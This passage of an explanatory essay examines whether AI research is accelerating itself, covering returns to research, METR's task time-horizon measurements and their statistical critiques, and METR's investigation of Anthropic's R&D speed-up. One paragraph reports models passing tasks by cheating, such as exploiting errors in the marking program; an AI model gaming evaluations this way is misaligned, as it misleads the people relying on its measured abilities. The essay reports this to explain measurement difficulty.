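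The second condition for an explosion is therefore that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for this too, again with a threshold of 1, and gets 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He infers it from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. This requires him to assume that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as a set of 96 test tasks, which may be far from true.

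Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it gave the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest did.

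### Rising costs and used-up gains

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in November 2026. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they found AI progress had sped up, but each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

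Their finding counts against the assumption, which Solomonoff and Yudkowsky made in their examples, that improvement stays equally easy. But needing more research for each improvement doesn't by itself put r below 1. For chips, each doubling also took more research than the last, and r was about 5. Spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort, because much of the money goes on computing power rather than on people looking for ideas.

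There are other reasons to expect r to fall. Tadepalli points out that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data, and each of these can be made only once. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

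Programmers know a related problem as Amdahl's law. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient but can't improve the other. The total computing power needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve holds it back. A measured r above 1 could therefore be accurate for a few years without leading to an explosion.

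### Whether more researchers can replace computing power

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations may be in the "double digits". Once an AI can do research as well as a top human scientist, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it. He thinks capabilities could then increase a thousandfold in a year, while a study based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that progress would become 2 to 20 times faster.

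AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on the final training of its products. Without more chips, a million new researchers would have to share the existing machines.

A simple version of this objection treats research effort as a product:

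research effort = C^γ × P^(1−γ)

where C is intellectual labour and P is everything physical, including laboratories and computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets γ at 0.7, because salaries make up about 70 per cent of research spending. With P fixed, doubling the labour then raises research effort by only 62 per cent, and an explosion requires r × γ to be above 1. So r would have to exceed 1.4 instead of 1. The 70 per cent is a figure for research of all kinds, and AI companies spend a much larger share on computers. If labour's share were a third, r would have to exceed 3, which is near the top of the published ranges.

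Even this version assumes that more labour always helps to some extent. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If a 10 per cent rise in wages, relative to the price of computing, leads companies to use about 10 per cent more computing power per researcher, σ is about 1. When σ is well above 1, the two inputs can largely replace each other, and when it is 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions.

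The value of σ has a large effect on an explosion. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then increases 1,000-fold while computing power stays the same. Research effort increases about 270-fold if σ is 2, 32-fold if σ is 1, and not quite twofold if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, it doesn't increase at all.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Their alternative model accounted for experiments on the largest models needing more computing power every year. In that model σ was close to 0, so more labour would achieve little. They had limited data on wages and research computing, and could not say which model was right.

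Whether each improvement takes more research than the last depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a result from a small model usually holds for a large one, a better researcher can choose more informative tests and run many of them with little computing power. A training method that halves the computing power needed for a given result also lets researchers repeat the experiment twice as often. But if companies must test ideas on models as large as their best ones, and those models keep growing, they will use the savings to run larger tests rather than more of them. The finding that methods improve faster in large models suggests that small tests miss some of what matters.

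More AI researchers may also add little for reasons unrelated to chips. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments in which many AI systems work on a problem in parallel. The groups finished many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems often diminished very quickly. His data come from today's systems, and he extrapolates from small groups to a billion. By contrast, many people credit a large group of AI agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

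Computing power won't stay fixed either, because companies can spend the income from better AI on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes both this economic feedback and the effect of automated research, and finds that together they can offset diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI companies already benefit from the economic feedback, but expect its wider form to be slower than the feedback through software. An explosion that relied on this wider feedback would be delayed by the need to build new factories and power stations.

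They also suggest avoiding the dispute over σ by measuring directly how much each gain in AI ability adds to the productivity of AI research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and has been rising. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the gap is much larger, and that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

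## The growth curves of AI systems since 2019

The chart most often cited as evidence of exponential progress in AI plots the length of task that each new model can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, first published it in March 2025. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart to Moore's law and reports that AI companies have competed to outscore one another on it. Many people who cite the trend, like many who cite Moore's law, know little about what was counted.

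### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes eight hours. The full version of a third, writing code that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

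METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The AI models then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. The function σ is an S-curve that describes how success varies with task length, so its shape doesn't imply that progress over time will level off.

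The hours in a model's time horizon measure how hard a task is for people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. In a note on limitations, METR (2026) lists as a common misreading the idea that a model with a 12-hour time horizon can work alone for 12 hours.

Kwa and his co-authors also read transcripts of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that had not worked. This happened in only 2 of 32 failures by o1, which OpenAI released a year later. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, and both models struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

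### From two seconds to more than 12 hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured the more recent models again. The table combines those results with earlier and later ones, and its last column gives METR's 95 per cent range.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
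| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

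From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. If it had doubled every seven months, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of less than two hours.

The original paper gave a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, with a range from 166 to 240) for 2019 to early 2025. METR's comparison of the two sets of tasks shows that the figure depends heavily on when the measurement starts.

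| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth speeds up in both columns, but the new tasks exaggerated the acceleration by lowering the estimates for old models and raising those for recent ones. The estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35 per cent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR attributes these changes to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new set.

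Growth was also fast outside METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. A computer can check the answers in all of these subjects.

### Why the newest values are hard to read

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails in order to locate the point where the model succeeds half the time. By 2026 it had few such tasks left. The enlarged set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times were estimates. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even this set as "nearly saturated".

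That is why the range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

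The estimates also depend on how the results are analysed. METR (2026) reported in March that a mistake in its fitting procedure had inflated the horizons of recent models. Correcting it lowered some of them by up to 20 per cent, about a third of a doubling. The January figures in the table above predate the correction.

Another problem is that a model can sometimes pass a task by cheating, for instance by exploiting an error in the program that marks it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Because there are so few long tasks, these decisions can greatly affect the estimated horizon. Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but a third of the passes involve cheating. With a curve as steep as METR typically finds, counting those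 passes as successes gives a horizon of about 26 hours, more than double the figure of about 10 hours from counting them as failures. Neither figure is obviously right, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating.

METR published a new version of the chart in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the tests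 useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check each attempt, and nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is good.

### The S-curve of February 2026

METR does not fit an S-curve to the growth of time horizons, because it sees no sign of a slowdown and early data give no reliable estimate of the ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits one to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. This curve matches the data better than METR's exponential does, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. On this curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published, and slows afterwards.

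The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10 per cent adds 324 to the total squared error, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold adds only 11. A curve can therefore score well by closely fitting the last few models, even if it is badly wrong about the first few years. METR avoided this problem by fitting its exponential on a logarithmic scale. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair for this reason.

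An S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes on the original tasks, so the fitted ceiling must have been about three and a half hours. The newest model in the data, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, would already have been at four fifths of that ceiling.

Later models went well past that ceiling. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks, but the paper's 15 models did not include it. That estimate alone was too uncertain to refute the curve. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the enlarged set of tasks. The new tasks explain part of the increase. They raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 per cent, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it only to about five and a half hours.

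Ge and his colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies two S-curves. One represents the basic ability of language models, and the other "reasoning", which means training models to work through a problem in steps before answering. In this model, the first curve is steepest in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The product of the two curves stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is a new breakthrough. Ge and his colleagues also prove that a product of several such curves can look exponential for as long as new ones keep starting, which resembles Kurzweil's account of computing.

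This forecast is harder to check because METR's original chart stopped in May 2026. The November update found continued exponential improvement on some tasks, which counts against a general plateau. So does a separate measure of Anthropic's unreleased models, which was still rising quickly in October. But the model was offered as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and these results don't refute its main point, which is that several years of exponential growth can depend on a few breakthroughs and the curve can't be used to tell whether another is coming.

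### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found that the second rise is much harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty varies with the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time.

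Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length much as METR had assumed. The new method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the old one did on all 12 measures tried. It mainly changed the estimates for models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

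Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They calculated an ability score for each model directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons. The steady rise on the chart therefore doesn't depend on the questionable part of the conversion.

The conversion from ability to task length matters more for forecasts. The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising with length in the same way beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability would quadruple the horizon. If month-long tasks were much harder, ability could rise steadily while the horizon hardly moved. Extending METR's line to tasks that take months therefore means forecasting how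 hard those tasks will be for AI, as well as how much the models will improve.

### Epoch's index and the money behind the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses models' test results, rather than human timings, to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that shares a test with each. The disadvantage is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

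In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By Naam's rule, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. The two results are not fully independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured. Their agreement still suggests that the trend is not limited to METR's tasks, though most AI tests share those tasks' bias towards questions with checkable answers.

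Anthropic's own version of the index is the measure that was still rising in October. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The case for a speed-up is weaker if only public models are counted. The blogger Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from those models could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate.

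Training compute has grown exponentially throughout this period. It grew about 3.6-fold a year, doubling every six and a half months, and better algorithms account for the rest of the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective computing. That doubling time is close to the seven months METR first found for horizons. The similarity fits the idea that computing drove the growth in horizons, but many quantities were growing exponentially in those years, and any two of them would appear to move together.

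Most of the extra computing came from larger budgets. If a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending has to grow about 2.6-fold a year to make up the rest. At that rate, a training budget of $100 million would reach $100 billion in just over seven years. Few companies could pay that, and after another seven years the budget would roughly equal the world's annual economic output. The horizon can keep doubling after spending slows only if better methods or cheaper chips contribute more than they have so far.

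The chart may also help to sustain the trend it shows, as the industry's roadmap did for chips. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, partly in the hope that the trend will continue. If investors came to expect the curve to flatten, companies would have less money to keep it rising.

### From the curve to a working day

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, gave the engineers' argument in a September 2025 essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared people who dismiss AI because of its current mistakes to those who dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020, when case numbers were small but doubling steadily. He thought it would be very surprising if years of consistent improvement suddenly stopped. He extended the trends and expected models to work on their own for eight-hour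 days by mid-2026, and at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of that year.

The comparison with epidemics is a good reason not to judge a fast-growing quantity by its present size. It is less useful for predicting how long growth will last, since epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. Schrittwieser's first forecast came true early on METR's chart, where Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at a 50% success rate in February. That rate would be too low for an employee given day-long assignments, so the forecast may not have come true at work.

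Horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. If it is five times shorter, METR's formula gives the following figures for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 24 minutes |
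| 99% | 3.5 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because METR has too few short tasks to measure such high success rates. But the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50 per cent one. If the same holds at 99 per cent, models will do 12-hour tasks with that reliability 7.7 doublings after they first do them half the time. That would take about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, or four and a half if it doubles every seven. If the trend lasts, requiring higher reliability delays the engineers' conclusion by years but doesn't refute it.

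Among tasks near its time horizon, where its overall success rate is about 50 per cent, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This makes the model more useful to someone who knows which tasks it can do, but retrying the others won't help much. The human testers were not very reliable either, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

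The stronger objection is that the tasks are unlike most work. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin calls the tasks contrived and says that METR's human testers were too few and too unrepresentative. METR's own paper lists several of the differences: its tasks involve no other people, rarely penalize a mistake and always have a result that a program can score. Models did worse on the messier tasks, though they improved on those at a similar rate.

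METR's task lengths also depend on who is timed. When contractors fixed problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. A task that counts as 12 hours on the chart might therefore take someone who knows the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

Naam compares the benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, models could do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter adjusted upwards by Naam for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 41 and 33 times as long. The contractors' slowness could explain much of the gap. If it accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, a gap of roughly two- to eightfold remains, which could plausibly be due to messier work at the companies.

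Naam reports that OpenAI's time horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend. A constant gap between the two would delay the forecasts by only a few doublings, just as an error in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power would. A widening gap means that the horizon takes longer to double on real work, so the delay grows with each doubling. But four months is a short period, and employees may give better models harder assignments, which would hide some of the improvement.

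### How recent forecasts have done

AI systems improved faster than METR's own trend implied. In April 2025 o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would have brought the best model to about five hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured. In its original paper, METR expected AI systems to handle month-long tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubles every four months from Opus 4.6 onward, it would reach that length in the spring of 2027, and if it doubles every seven months, in the spring of 2028.

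This weakens an early sceptical reading of the paper. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the study gave little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Its caution about replacing workers has held up better than its case against those forecasts. METR's staff were surprised too, and one of them wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, after the release of Opus 4.6, that it was no longer plausible that AI agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. She guessed that the true horizon would by then be over 100 hours on METR's kind of software task, but doubted that anyone could measure it.

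The most aggressive forecasts have nevertheless been too fast on this measure. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, models complete months-long tasks by late 2026. Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated from Anthropic's index that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about a quarter of a working month. Naam compares the scenario with real work at OpenAI and Google and puts its error at more than a hundredfold. Zvi, by contrast, thinks AI is speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's timetable, so the scenario's accuracy depends on whether it was meant to predict task length or research speed.

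In the spring of 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, rejected enthusiasts' more modest forecast that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take people over an hour. He said it did not pass the "sniff test", alluding to models that could not count the letters in "strawberry". A year later models could do many well-specified programming tasks that take people a full day, which his example gave no reason to expect. But he was probably right about messy work, since even in the autumn of 2026, by the companies' own figures, models were reliable only on tasks of minutes rather than hours.

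## Whether AI is now speeding up AI research

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, so recursive self-improvement has begun in Ord's broad sense of the term. People disagree about how much it speeds up progress and whether each gain in speed leads to a larger one. Most of the evidence comes from inside the companies, which choose what to publish.

### What the companies have measured

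In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared programs, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic later tried to measure its research as a whole. Its R&D Automation Index grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of measured work at that level rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but no area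 had reached AL5.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If employees handed over to AI tasks they could have done just as quickly themselves, the score would rise, but the research would take as long as before. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to judge work that AI produced.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that by August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day that a human researcher worked. That figure counts running time, including failed attempts.

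Naam cites less favourable figures from OpenAI. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. In a project of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before, a model would finish alone about 22 per cent of the time. With a researcher correcting its mistakes, the same model could still save a lot of work.

Google has published less. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Neither man gave a measurement that outsiders could check.

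### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results. Suppose coding takes half their time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instantaneous, they could finish twice as many projects but would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that Anthropic's staff now write more code for each project, or that coding had taken far more than half their time.

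In a note published in July, Thomas Kwa, who led METR's first study of time horizons, concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). A standard economic formula shows how this could happen. If research output is proportional to the square root of the code written times the square root of everything else, then eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

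The answer depends on how much weight the formula gives to code. With a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the same increase would multiply output by only 1.7. Kwa also assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and he warns that some of his colleagues disagree. A commenter under his note on LessWrong objects that although people can test more ideas when code is easier to produce, they may find good ones about as often as before.

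Experiments on individual programmers give smaller effects. In early 2025 METR found that open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they used AI. When it repeated the experiment with later tools, developers from the first study took 18 per cent less time and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but the confidence intervals for both estimates included zero. METR (2026) thinks that AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, but that the experiment may have missed those who benefited most, because not every developer or task was included.

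Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In earlier research, people overestimated how much time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points, according to METR's May 2026 post on surveys. With an error of that size, someone who took 20 per cent longer with AI would report having saved 20 per cent.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from spring 2026, gives a more moderate estimate for the companies themselves, with research engineering sped up about 1.4-fold at the start of the year and 1.6-fold at OpenAI and Anthropic within months. Progress as a whole would have sped up by less, because research engineering is the part of the work where AI helps most directly.

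### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked with Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and records of how efficient training had become. They also interviewed about 15 members of Anthropic's staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi quotes the report at length.

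METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. Overall, METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

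According to The Indian Express, much of the new evidence came from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. Training compute had been growing exponentially for years, which could help explain steady progress, but it could explain a faster pace only if its growth had also sped up. METR had figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work, and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused it.

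This made the result more surprising. METR had reasoned that because progress gets harder and depends on compute, a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes this reasoning. The use of AI in research had increased enormously during the same period, so it was an obvious candidate for that other factor.

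METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". The public evidence for this figure comes partly from ruling out compute as an explanation and partly from interviews and surveys, which were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% figure is therefore much less certain than the acceleration itself.

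The surveys can't support a precise figure. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, if half of a project became 12 times as fast, the whole project would become only about 1.8 times as fast.

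METR had criticized such evidence before. In a review published in May, it objected to the small sample, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### How METR's estimate compares with Anthropic's

Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace caused by AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document published the same month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. Most of the apparent contradiction between the September statement and METR's November figures disappears when the causes of the speed-up are separated.

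If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI has then made progress 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6 times, as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is close to Anthropic's estimate and short of a doubling. But METR's range is wide enough to include a doubling caused by AI, and by October METR had data from models that Anthropic had not finished training in September.

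METR reviewed both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and still concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

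Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to state that they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

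Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and rapid progress attracts investors. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies let it use their models for free. These are reasons to want the evidence published, but only weak reasons to think the result is wrong, since METR had criticized Anthropic's earlier claims and its researchers had access to the data behind them.

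More seriously, METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the starting point for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20 per cent faster, the estimated acceleration would fall from 1.9-fold to about 1.6-fold. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth of AI's practical effects.

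Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI tested different curves against four measures of AI ability and found an acceleration in three of them, which it attributed to reasoning models. Two straight lines, the later one steeper, generally fitted best. A new training method can therefore raise the pace once without causing it to keep rising.

Combined figures for several companies can also mislead. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company sped up. METR avoided this problem by studying one company, though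 its result may not apply to the others.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

Ramez Naam wrote his case against an imminent explosion in September, before METR's report. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway process that leads to superintelligence. He sees real progress on the first two types, which include powerful models that help train smaller ones. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but thinks even this would not lead to a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

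His main reason is that AI research has diminishing returns, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which implies a much wider gap than Cunningham and colleagues found. They found a 9 per cent gain in research productivity per point on Epoch's index, compared with the 15 per cent required.

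Those percentages compound. At about 14 points a year, a gain of 9 per cent per point makes research 3.3 times as productive after a year, and a gain of 15 per cent makes it 7.1 times as productive. But the research also gets harder as the score rises, so either gain may not be enough for an explosion.

A simple model shows what follows. Suppose each point raises research productivity by a rate b and makes the next point harder by a rate d, while staff and computing power together grow at a steady rate g. If the score rises by v points a year, productivity grows at the rate bv and difficulty at the rate dv. The pace is steady when

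g + bv = dv, so v = g/(d − b).

Without help from AI, b is zero and the pace is g/d, so the feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − b/d). If the 15 per cent threshold is the rate at which research gets harder, b/d is about 0.6 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If the feedback needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger, as Naam believes, b/d is between 0.1 and 0.2.

| b/d | Pace compared with no help from AI | Whose estimate of the feedback |
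|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | Naam, low |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | Naam, high |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | – |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
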